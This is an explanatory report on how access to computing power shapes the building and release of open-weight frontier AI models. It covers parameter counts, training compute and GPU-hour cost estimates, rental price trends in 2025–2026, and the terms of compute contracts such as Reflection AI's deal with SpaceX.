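# Compute deals and open-weight frontier models: how access to computing power shapes who can build and release them

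## What is an open-weight frontier model, and why does building one depend on access to chips?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights, run the model and alter it. The best-known AI companies usually keep their weights to themselves. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) describes the usual arrangement at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which the customer submits a prompt through an interface known as an API and receives a response.

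A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Recent open-weight models have been near that level rather than at it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long after a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on a common index each major open model with the same score had its weights released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December. Several earlier flagships also lagged by roughly two to six months. The method counts only publicly available models, so the gap to closed laboratories' private models could be larger.

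### What the developer releases

Most of these models are only open-weight, though people often call them "open source". Nathan Lambert, who helped build the OLMo family of models, defines both terms in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). Open weights means releasing the trained weights alone, while open source means also releasing the training data and code, so that others can replicate or study the work. OLMo meets the open-source standard, as does Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because much of their training data is public, but not all of it.

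The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, is a little more lenient about data. Its definition of open-source AI accepts "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data in place of the data itself, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025). Few developers provide even that information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires.

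A model's licence is the contract that governs its use. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, publishes its V4.1-Flash model under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, modify and resell it. Other licences carry conditions. A company that sells access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Meta's Muse Spark Open needs a separate agreement once it passes $20 million in revenue, and Lambert does not count such terms as open source. Linåker and colleagues would go further and reserve even the phrase "open model" for releases under open-source licences. In looser, common usage, a model is open-weight if the public can download its weights.

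How openly a model is released doesn't change how much hardware its original training took. If the developer released all the data and code, someone else could in principle repeat the training, but they would still need enough chips to run it.

Developers also decide model by model whether to publish the weights. In December 2026, DeepSeek adopted a policy that bases this decision on capability, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones in areas such as cyberattacks and biological risk. It can release a model that falls below the strongest open-weight reference. A model that matches or exceeds that reference needs further analysis, mitigation and approval, and at the highest tier DeepSeek cannot publish the weights without documented evidence of a safety margin.

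### Total and active parameters

Developers usually describe a model's size by its total parameters and its active parameters. The two differ in mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest open-weight models. These networks contain many sub-networks, called "experts", and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token (a word or a piece of one). The total counts every parameter in the network and determines how much memory the model occupies. The active count covers only the parameters used for any one token and determines how much computation each token requires.

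Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion total parameters and about 104 billion active ones, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so it uses a little under 4 per cent of its parameters for each token. Some model names include both figures, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model, which has 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active, runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights would fill about 1.6 terabytes, so they fit on the two machines only if compressed to roughly one byte each. The memory in one machine delivers 1.2 terabytes a second. At that rate, reading the 42 gigabytes of active parameters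 for each token takes about 35 milliseconds, while reading all 816 gigabytes would take about two-thirds of a second, which is too slow for most uses.

### Which stages need many chips at once

Two desktop machines can run a model of this size, but training one requires access to thousands of chips.

Linåker and colleagues call pretraining the "most resource-intensive stage" of development. The developer starts with an untrained model and repeatedly adjusts its weights to predict a massive body of text, which produces a base model. Nearly all large developers do this on GPUs, chips that perform many calculations in parallel and mostly come from Nvidia. No single GPU could finish in a useful time, so the developer divides the work among thousands. Each chip handles its own share of the text or of the network, and the chips have to combine their results before the next step can begin, so a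 slow link or a failed chip delays the rest. Pretraining therefore requires a cluster of many GPUs, normally in one place, with very fast connections between them and all available for the same weeks or months.

Post-training then turns the base model into a usable product. The model learns partly by imitating curated answers and increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Reinforcement learning now uses many chips, though it used to look like a minor final step. According to Kimi, K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", applied across hundreds of kinds of task.

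In reinforcement learning, separate groups of machines can share the work of generating attempts, which means running the model many times, but updating the weights still takes a tightly linked cluster. In one public example, a team led by the Chinese chip company Huawei used about 1,000 of its Ascend 910C chips to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). Another model could take far more or far fewer chips, since a developer can do as much reinforcement learning as it can afford.

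Inference, or running a finished model, is easier than training to spread across separate groups of chips. Each copy of the model fits on a small group that doesn't need to communicate with the others, so a company can serve more customers by adding copies in any building with room. The total computing power required can still be enormous, and the cost affects even modest users. In the developer survey that Mozilla published, 27 per cent of 1,411 respondents named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, more than named any other problem.

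Training and inference also make different demands on the chip. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reports that Chinese chipmakers have had success with inference but still struggle with training.

### From the chip maker to the user

The supply chain starts with the chip maker, usually Nvidia. A data centre owner buys the chips and provides the building, electricity, cooling and network. A cloud company, which may own the data centre or lease space in one, rents out the computing time. The largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips, such as Nebius and CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. The model developer rents computing time from these companies to train its model, then publishes the weights, typically on Hugging Face, a website that stores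 models for download. A host loads the weights onto its own or rented chips and sells access to users. Users with enough hardware can run the model themselves.

For example, Reflection AI, a New York startup, signed a $6.3 billion deal with SpaceX in June 2026 for access to Nvidia's GB300 chips at the Colossus 2 data centre, and added a $1 billion deal with Nebius in July, Forlini reports. In October it released the weights of its first model, Beam, which has 501 billion parameters.

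Companies rarely have only one role in the supply chain. SpaceX acts as both data centre owner and cloud in its deal with Reflection. Nebius rents chips to Reflection and also hosts Meta's open model. Amazon is a hyperscaler and has its own open-weight model. Nvidia makes the chips, publishes the Nemotron models and has invested in both Reflection and Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. A developer's supplier may well also be its shareholder or its competitor.

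### Why developers rent, and why they book early

Most developers rent computing power because they cannot afford to build their own clusters. Reflection was founded in March 2024, and its two deals total $7.3 billion, about 29 per cent of the $25 billion at which investors valued the company. To own a comparable cluster, a startup of that age would have to raise the purchase price upfront, secure a site and a power supply, and keep the chips busy between training runs. It would also risk a better generation of chips arriving before it had recovered the cost of the old one. Renting shifts much of this burden to the supplier.

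Meta, Amazon and Alibaba are exceptions because they operate data centres for their other businesses and can train on their own machines. So are a few research projects that have used public supercomputers. For example, the BigScience Workshop, a collaboration of more than 1,000 contributors, trained its BLOOM model on a French supercomputer with state support.

Developers reserve chips in advance because training a frontier model requires thousands of identical chips on one network, all available at the same time for months. Without a reservation, other customers would normally be using some of them. A developer that needs only a few GPUs for an afternoon can use whatever a cloud provider has spare. Suppliers also want early commitments because they must order chips and build capacity long before they collect any rent, and a signed customer makes that spending easier to finance.

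Somebody has to assemble the cluster and do all of this before the public has anything to download. Open-source software can begin with a few volunteers and grow through small contributions. Most open language models instead follow a "develop-then-release" pattern, with little outside collaboration until the weights are out, according to Linåker and colleagues, who interviewed developers from 14 open projects.

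### The main developers in late 2026

The table gives a recent open-weight model from each of the main developers. DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash in September (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*) and updated it in October. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with a September date, and Inferse's catalogue *Open-Weight Models in 2026* lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Mistral's entry, taken from *Open source* by the news tracker AIAIAI.FYI, is a search model with 1.24 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model, though Mistral also publishes general language models.

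Information about chips is harder to find than information about models. Meta lists the makes of chip that Muse Spark Open runs on but does not name the ones that trained it. Thinking Machines disclosed that it trained its Inkling model on Nvidia's latest systems, and it has reportedly signed a multibillion-dollar contract with Google Cloud, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*. DeepSeek's partnership with Huawei has so far covered inference, but *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports a plan to extend it to training.

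| Developer | Country | Recent open-weight model | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | US | Beam (October 2026) | Nvidia chips rented from SpaceX and Nebius |
| Thinking Machines Lab | US | Inkling (July 2026) | Nvidia systems; reported Google Cloud contract |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron series | Its own chips |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Own data centres; training chips unconfirmed |
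| Amazon | US | Ergo (December 2026) | Own cloud; training chips unconfirmed |
| Arcee | US | Trinity series | Unconfirmed |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | Huawei for inference; training chips unconfirmed |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 (September 2026) | Unconfirmed |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-35B-A3B (December 2026) | Own cloud; training chips unconfirmed |
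| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Unconfirmed |
| Mistral | France | Clipstral | Unconfirmed |

In late 2026, the companies with the easiest access to chips do not seem to make the best open-weight models. The leading model is Chinese, about three months ahead of Amazon's on Raschka's measure, even though United States export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, points out that neither of the models Meta and Reflection released in October matched the top Chinese ones on a widely used test of command-line tasks, by the companies' own published scores. Training at this scale takes a great many chips, yet some of the developers with the most trouble getting them are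 ahead, so it is unclear whether access to chips decides who can build and release such models.

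## How much computing power does such a model take, and what does it cost to rent?

A developer can estimate the compute for pretraining from two numbers, the model's active parameters and the number of tokens in its training text:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training compute is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication. For each token the network predicts, the chips multiply each active parameter by a number and add the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. They then work backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more, for a total of about six. Only active parameters count, because the chips skip the experts that the router leaves out. This estimate omits most of the computation in attention, the part of the network that relates each token to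 earlier ones, so the true count is usually somewhat higher.

To convert this into GPU-hours, the developer divides by the speed of the chips:

GPU-hours = compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait. Chips often wait for data from their memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a chip achieves. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Nvidia's B300 can reach roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Using 8-bit numbers doubles that, but the coarser rounding can make training less stable.

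### Trinity Large: a worked example

Arcee, a small American company, has disclosed enough about its Trinity Large model to test the formula. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, give it 400 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones. Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 B300s. The estimate is therefore:

6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

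At 40 per cent utilisation, a common planning assumption, the run would have needed about 410,000 GPU-hours, or a little over eight days on that cluster. It took 33 days, according to the technology news site The Decoder. That comes to 2,048 GPUs × 24 hours × 33 days, or about 1.62 million GPU-hours, four times the estimate. Each chip averaged about 227 trillion useful operations a second, a tenth of its BF16 peak.

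Attention explains little of the difference, since it would add at most about a fifth to the operation count, going by the layer sizes in the technical report. The new hardware probably mattered more. Early versions of PyTorch, the software Arcee's training program is built on, did not fully support the B300, and some later versions ran slower, so the team had to try different builds to find one that worked well. Some of the GPUs also developed intermittent faults.

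The model's design also makes high utilisation difficult. Activating only 13 billion of 400 billion parameters reduces the arithmetic, but the chips still have to send every token to its experts and collect the results. Nvidia explains in an account of its training benchmarks that communication takes up a larger share of the time as the arithmetic per token falls.

In one of those benchmarks, Nvidia reached 1,648 trillion operations a second per GPU while training a DeepSeek model on 256 GB300 chips, which belong to the same generation as the B300. At that speed, training Trinity Large would have taken only four and a half days. The comparison favors Nvidia, which ran a short, tuned test on a model with nearly three times as many active parameters and probably used 8-bit arithmetic. But Nvidia also reports that its software changes to TorchTitan, the program that Arcee had adapted, made training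 about six times faster on the same hardware. An estimate of GPU-hours from the formula alone can therefore be several times too high or too low, even when the operation count is about right.

### What the GPU-hours cost

Rental prices for these chips vary widely. At the end of November 2026, the implied rental price of a B300 was $10.85 per GPU-hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which is based on cloud providers' listings, gives a median posted price of $5.45 for the newest generation of chips earlier that month. That category includes some much cheaper chips, such as the RTX 5090, which Nvidia sells for gaming PCs, so $5.45 is probably low for a B300. The table applies both prices to Trinity Large and to the reinforcement learning run for Reflection's Beam.

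| Run | GPU-hours | Cost at $5.45 an hour | Cost at $10.85 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large, pretraining | 1.62 million | $8.8 million | $17.6 million |
| Beam, reinforcement learning | up to 7.06 million | $38 million | $77 million |

The Decoder reports that Trinity Large alone cost Arcee $20 million, but Arcee, quoted in Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, described that sum as the cost of four models over six months, including salaries, data and storage as well as compute. At $10.85 an hour, pretraining Trinity Large would have left only $2.4 million for everything else. Arcee almost certainly paid a lower rate, which is plausible because it trained the model around the end of 2025, before most of the price rises described below.

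Kimi K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active parameters, eight times as many as Trinity Large, so training a model of its size on the same 17 trillion tokens would take eight times the compute. If the chips again ran at a tenth of their peak, the run would need about 13 million GPU-hours and cost $141 million at the higher price. Better utilisation could cut the cost severalfold, while training on more text would raise it.

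### Beam's reinforcement learning run

The formula is less useful for reinforcement learning, where it is simpler to count the chips and how long they run. The model has to generate its attempts one token at a time, which often leaves the chips idle while data arrives from memory, and the attempts vary greatly in length. The developer may also discard some of them before updating the weights.

Reflection used 10,500 GB300s over four weeks, Marshall reports. If every chip ran around the clock, the run took 10,500 × 24 × 28, or about 7.06 million GPU-hours. This is an upper limit, since some chips may have been idle or joined late. The run could have taken more than four times as many GPU-hours as all of Trinity Large's pretraining. At the B300 price, it would cost up to $77 million, about half of the $150 million a month that Reflection pays SpaceX for chips, according to Axios' *Open-source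 AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

In those four weeks the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks, known as rollouts. Each one therefore took at most about four GPU-minutes on average, which would cost 77 cents at the higher price. A single attempt at a programming problem, for example, is cheap, but the method needs so many attempts that the total cost rises quickly.

Pretraining Beam took further compute. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Reflection trained the model on several thousand GPUs over two months. Every thousand GPUs running for two months would use about 1.4 million GPU-hours. It isn't clear whether the two months include the four weeks of reinforcement learning, so adding this figure to the one for reinforcement learning could count some hours twice.

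### What the final run leaves out

The cost of the final run is the easiest to calculate, but it can make a model look much cheaper than it was because it leaves out failed runs. Arcee's first attempts at Trinity Large began well, but the router sent tokens to the experts more and more unevenly until some experts "collapsed" and the model stopped improving. Sirovatka and colleagues tried a lower learning rate and other small fixes, each of which helped only for a while. Short of time, they then made six changes at once, and training stabilized. One was to replace 8-bit arithmetic with BF16, which made training somewhat slower. They did not have time to test which of the six had solved the problem.

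Arcee had also trained two smaller models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini. It built Mini mainly to find problems before the expensive run, and Nano when it had some compute to spare. Nano trained for a little over 30 days and Mini for about 45, each on up to 512 H200s, an older Nvidia chip. Together they took around 0.9 million GPU-hours and, by the formula, about 18 per cent as much compute as Trinity Large.

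Producing the training text also takes compute. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, generated more than 8 trillion tokens of it for Arcee by having language models rewrite web pages and computer code. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. Assuming the rewriting models had 8 billion active parameters, they would have used about a tenth as much compute as Trinity Large's pretraining. Larger models would have used proportionally more.

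Post-training adds to the cost. Arcee used most of its cluster time for pretraining, so the first version of Trinity Large received only light post-training. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, told Interconnects that the company wanted to do another month of reinforcement learning. On all 2,048 chips, that would take about 1.5 million GPU-hours, nearly as many as pretraining took.

Reinforcement learning also needs ordinary processors, or CPUs. When a model practises writing software, it runs its code in an isolated computer called a sandbox. Reflection used about 1.3 billion sandboxes, and those running at the peak occupied 883,006 virtual CPUs on Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, about 84 for every GPU in the run. If a virtual CPU cost 3 cents an hour, an assumed but ordinary cloud price, the peak would have cost about $26,000 an hour, compared with $114,000 for the GPUs.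 The average hourly cost was probably lower. The research firm SemiAnalysis says the number of active sandboxes "fluctuates greatly" as attempts finish or the system drops them. Slow sandboxes can also waste GPU time, because the model has to wait for each one to start and respond before continuing.

The 1.3 billion sandboxes include those used for evaluations and experiments, while the final run made a little over 100 million attempts. If each attempt used one sandbox, roughly nine-tenths of the sandboxes served some other purpose. The share of GPU time could be different, since an evaluation can be very short and one attempt may use several sandboxes. Still, the gap suggests that Reflection did a great deal of testing around the run.

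The ratio of total research compute to final-run compute is therefore hard to estimate. For Arcee, Nano and Mini alone bring it to about 1.2, and the failed runs, generated text and post-training would push it higher. The ratio of costs is larger. If Arcee paid $5 an hour for its B300s, pretraining Trinity Large cost about $8 million and the whole project cost 2.5 times as much. The ratio may well be higher at a company that runs more experiments, because Arcee had little time for them and borrowed many of its methods from published work.

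Running the model after its release is a separate cost. Users put 3.37 trillion tokens through the preview version of Trinity Large in its first two months on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, according to Nvidia's profile of Arcee. At two operations per active parameter per token, that would take about 7 per cent as much compute as pretraining. A popular model could eventually use more compute serving users than it used in training, but when the weights are open, other companies can host the model and pay for some of that compute.

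### Why connected chips cost more

All these estimates assume fast links between the chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, the GPUs exchange tokens at every layer that contains experts, both when predicting and when working backwards from the error. If the links are slow, adding chips beyond a certain point does not speed up training.

Suppliers reduce the delay with expensive networking. Nvidia's GB300 system puts 72 GPUs in one rack and gives each a 1.8-terabyte-a-second connection to the others, so most of the traffic between experts can stay inside the rack. A second, slower network connects the racks at 800 gigabits a second per GPU. In Nvidia's tests, going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs on this equipment reduced the speed of each GPU by only 1.5 to 3 per cent, depending on the software. Arcee, whose servers had eight GPUs each, arranged the model so that tokens travelled between experts only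 within a server.

The customer pays for the switches, cables and network cards as well as the chips, but training on scattered chips can cost more. If scattered chips cost half as much per hour but were idle so much of the time that they trained at a quarter of the speed, the run would take four times as long and cost twice as much.

Stoppages add to the cost, since each idle hour on 10,500 GPUs wastes about $114,000 at the higher rental price. Arcee kept spare servers ready and set an alarm to go off if no training step finished within three minutes. Reflection built a system that returned the run to an earlier point when it found certain errors in the data, and the company says the run had almost no downtime.

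SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a spring 2026 analysis of the rental market, describes long-term deals for clusters of 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s or more, in which AI companies help design the network and storage. A small customer may still pay more per chip per hour, because suppliers charge less for commitments of several years. The premium for a connected cluster is visible only in comparisons between rentals of the same chip for the same length of time.

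### Rental prices in 2025 and 2026

Renting became cheaper for most of 2025. The longest public price record is for Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022. A one-year contract typically cost $2.70 to $3.40 per GPU-hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 by October 2025, according to the price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Prices then rose sharply. The table gives the middle half of prices in each period. On-demand customers pay by the hour without a contract.

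| Period | H100, on demand | H100, one-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $2.70–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| July 2025 | $2.25–3.00 | $1.70–2.00 |
| October 2025 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | Sold out | $1.80–2.35 |
| April 2026 | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

Most people in the market had expected H100s to keep getting cheaper as newer chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the price rise to growing use of AI agents, image and video generators, and open-weight models. Memory prices also rose steeply, which made new servers so expensive that some cloud companies delayed or abandoned their plans to expand. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. When SemiAnalysis asked suppliers for just 64 H100s or H200s, half had none left.

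Posted prices barely reflected any of this. On-demand H100s stayed at $2.20 to $3.00 an hour until they sold out, because suppliers seldom change those prices before all their chips are rented. Contract prices are a better guide to what a developer would pay for a training cluster, but customers and suppliers negotiate them privately. SemiAnalysis relies on surveys and on deals it helps arrange, and its role in those deals gives it a commercial interest in the market it describes.

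Prices rose even though the supply of chips was growing quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by the research group Epoch AI. But the largest customers increased their spending faster. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though part of that growth may reflect higher prices. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, which works out to more than $20 million, Arcee's entire budget, every five hours.

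The price record for newer chips is shorter and harder to interpret. Sarı's median rental price for the latest generation rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Some of that increase probably comes from expensive chips such as the B300 joining the list, rather than from higher prices for the same chip. For the generation that includes the H100, the median rose only from $1.35 to $1.60.

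By late November 2026, the shortage showed signs of easing. The B300's rental price fell 5.7 per cent in one week, although prices for the B200, H100 and H200 all rose. SpaceX cut its rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B300 and GB300, from $15.50 an hour to about $11 after Anthropic handed some chips back, according to the commentator Parekh (2026) in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. That cut would save about $32 million on a run the size of Beam's. Brokers also say some AI startups are quietly trying to rent out servers they reserved but no longer need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*.

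Lower GPU rents help a developer that has yet to book a cluster, but one that signed at a higher price may have to keep paying it. Rents also don't show what users pay to run a finished model. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents and the prices companies charge per token moved in opposite directions during 2026. A developer therefore cannot count on being able to charge more when its chip costs rise.

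## What does a compute contract commit each side to?

A compute contract reserves chips for one customer for a set period, usually in return for a fixed monthly fee. News reports tend to multiply the fee by the number of months, which can give several times what the customer has to pay. In May and June 2026, SpaceX signed contracts with Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI worth more than $80 billion by that method. In its results for the quarter, SpaceX (2026) counted only $14.1 billion of "contracted sales" from its new cloud agreements, because it leaves out any period that either side can cancel.

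### Chips, dates and price

A developer that wants to train a model needs its chips on one fast network, so the contract has to specify the number and type of chips, their location and the network. The supplier usually bears the risk that chips break, while the customer bears the risk that they go out of date. A developer that reserves GB300s until 2029 will probably still be paying for them after Nvidia releases faster chips.

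Suppliers usually install a large cluster in batches over a ramp period, during which the customer pays a reduced fee. If the supplier is late, it loses rent and delays the developer's work. SpaceX's contract with Google divides that risk explicitly, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, a review of the terms SpaceX filed by the newsletter capefearadvisors (2026). SpaceX had until 30 September to deliver about 110,000 GPUs, with a month's grace. After that, Google could cancel, or accept fewer chips and pay proportionally less. Google would still have had to find the missing chips elsewhere.

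The ramp discount can be large. One customer provided 19.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter, or about $1.5 billion, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* infers that it was Anthropic. If so, Anthropic's ramp months brought in about 60 per cent of the full rate, since two months at its full fee would have been $2.5 billion, although accounting rules can spread revenue differently from the bills.

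A fixed price protects the customer if rents rise and the supplier if they fall. If the fee includes electricity, the supplier also bears the risk of higher power prices. Longer contracts have lower hourly rates, but customers have to guess several years ahead how many chips they will need, which is difficult for a startup that has yet to release a model.

### Who pays when the chips sit idle

A take-or-pay term requires the customer to pay the fee whether or not it uses the chips. Suppose a developer pays $11 per GPU-hour but keeps only 60 per cent of its chips busy, perhaps because its training data isn't ready. Each GPU-hour it uses then costs $18.33. A flat monthly fee for reserved capacity has the same effect, even if the contract doesn't call it take-or-pay.

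Some suppliers also ask for a prepayment, which they credit against later bills. A 20 per cent prepayment on a $1 billion contract gives the supplier $200 million towards buying the chips. The customer is in effect lending the supplier money, and could lose some of it if the supplier fails before delivering.

A termination clause can undo much of this. The supplier bears the risk of falling demand if the customer can leave early, and the customer risks losing its chips during a shortage if the supplier can end the contract. SpaceX's contracts let either side terminate, so they carry both risks.

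A developer that can't end its contract early can still recover some of the cost by subletting spare chips, if the contract allows it. However, it will probably be doing so when other customers are also trying to get rid of capacity. Suppliers often restrict subletting because the developer would compete with them for customers, and because they need to know who is using the hardware.

Service guarantees cover breakdowns. A supplier that promises 99 per cent availability can be down for a little over seven hours a month without owing anything. Beyond that, it typically credits the developer's bill, but the credit is worth much less to the developer than the lost time. For training, it matters a great deal whether the guarantee applies to each rack or to the whole cluster. The 10,500 GB300s that Reflection used for Beam's reinforcement learning would fill 146 racks of 72. If each rack worked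 99 per cent of the time and they failed independently, all 146 would be working at once only 23 per cent of the time. A developer therefore needs a guarantee for the whole cluster, or spare racks.

### Reflection's contract with SpaceX

In June 2026, Reflection agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month from 1 July for GB300 chips at the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis. The price and length of the contract come from Reflection's own announcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks Multibillion-Dollar Computing Deal With Reflection* (2026), whereas SpaceX described its Anthropic and Google contracts in filings for its share sale. SpaceX's results for the quarter give a total for all its new cloud agreements without naming the customers.

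Most reports say that the contract runs "through 2029". Quartz, citing CNBC, specifies the end of that year, which makes 42 payments:

42 × $150 million = $6.3 billion

DoNews' *SpaceX与Reflection签63亿美元算力合同* (2026), a machine-written item on a Chinese news site, gives the same $6.3 billion total but an end date of June 2029. The date and total cannot both be right, because 36 payments would total only $5.4 billion. Google's contract with SpaceX ends in June 2029, so the item may have used that contract's date by mistake. The $6.3 billion total could also be slightly high, since Axios mentions an initial ramp period and the first payments may have been smaller.

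Either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice once the first three months are over. If Reflection had given notice on 1 October, it would have left at the end of December after six payments:

6 × $150 million = $900 million

That is one-seventh of the reported total. Since October, the firm commitment at any one time has been smaller, at three payments, or $450 million. SpaceX has promised no more than three months of computing power in return. In practice, the deal is a three-month rental that renews at the same price until either company cancels.

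### How many chips the fee rents

The main reports of the deal give neither the price per chip nor the number of chips. The number can be estimated by dividing the monthly fee of $150 million by the roughly 730 hours in a month and then by an assumed hourly price per chip. The fee probably also covers processors, storage, networking and electricity, and the prices below include these where SpaceX's customers pay for them together with the chips.

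Two of the prices come from SpaceX's other contracts. Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs and related equipment, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for the share sale. The third is the rent SpaceX charged for Nvidia's Blackwell chips before it cut its rates in the autumn.

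| Assumed price per GPU-hour | Where the price comes from | GPUs for $150 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| $5.27 | Anthropic's average at SpaceX | 39,000 |
| $11.46 | Google's average at SpaceX | 17,900 |
| $15.50 | SpaceX's earlier Blackwell rent | 13,300 |

Anthropic's low average rate is probably a poor guide, because many of its chips are older. It rents all of the Colossus 1 data centre, whose more than 220,000 GPUs include H100s and H200s, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. If Anthropic pays $2.50 an hour for each of those GPUs, about the April price of a one-year H100 contract, its other 105,000 or so chips cost $11.07 an hour each, close to Google's rate. This is only a rough check, because Colossus 1 also has some newer chips. Reflection rents GB300s, so about 18,000 chips seems the most likely number.

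Reflection's own training run supports the same conclusion. If $150 million a month bought only the 10,500 chips used to train Beam, Reflection would be paying $19.57 per chip per hour, more than any of the prices above. It probably had several thousand other chips for experiments or for running the model.

### How the other contracts compare

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX now have the same exit terms as Reflection's. Under the original prospectus, which Willison (2026) quoted on 20 May, either side could end the contracts on 90 days' notice, with no minimum period. The amended version adds an initial three-month minimum. The calculation by capefearadvisors omits this minimum and puts Anthropic's firm commitment at no more than $3.8 billion. Including it raises the ceiling to $7.5 billion.

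| Supplier and customer | Full monthly fee | Runs until | Reported total | Earliest exit | Most the customer must pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and Anthropic | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | Nearly $45 billion | 90 days' notice after three months | $7.5 billion |
| SpaceX and Google | $920 million | June 2029 | $30.4 billion | 90 days' notice after December 2026 | $5.5 billion |
| SpaceX and Reflection | $150 million | December 2029 | $6.3 billion | 90 days' notice after three months | $900 million |
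| Nebius and Reflection | Unconfirmed | 2029 | More than $1 billion | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The last column shows six months at the full fee for each SpaceX customer, ignoring ramp discounts. The three amounts add up to $13.9 billion, close to the $14.1 billion of contracted sales that SpaceX reported. The match may be partly coincidence, because ramp fees would change each amount and SpaceX also signed a compute agreement with Cursor, a maker of coding software, in the same quarter. Still, it suggests that SpaceX values Reflection's contract at about $0.9 billion.

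Reflection's July 2026 contract with Nebius is also for GB300s. The Next Web's *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (2026) puts it at more than $1 billion through 2029. If the payments began immediately and are equal, they come to about $24 million a month, enough for some 3,000 chips at $11 an hour. The contract is nominally a sixth the size of the SpaceX contract, but it could commit the supplier to more. If Nebius cannot cancel, it owes Reflection $1 billion of computing time. SpaceX was initially bound for six months, worth $900 million, and since October has owed only the next three months' worth.

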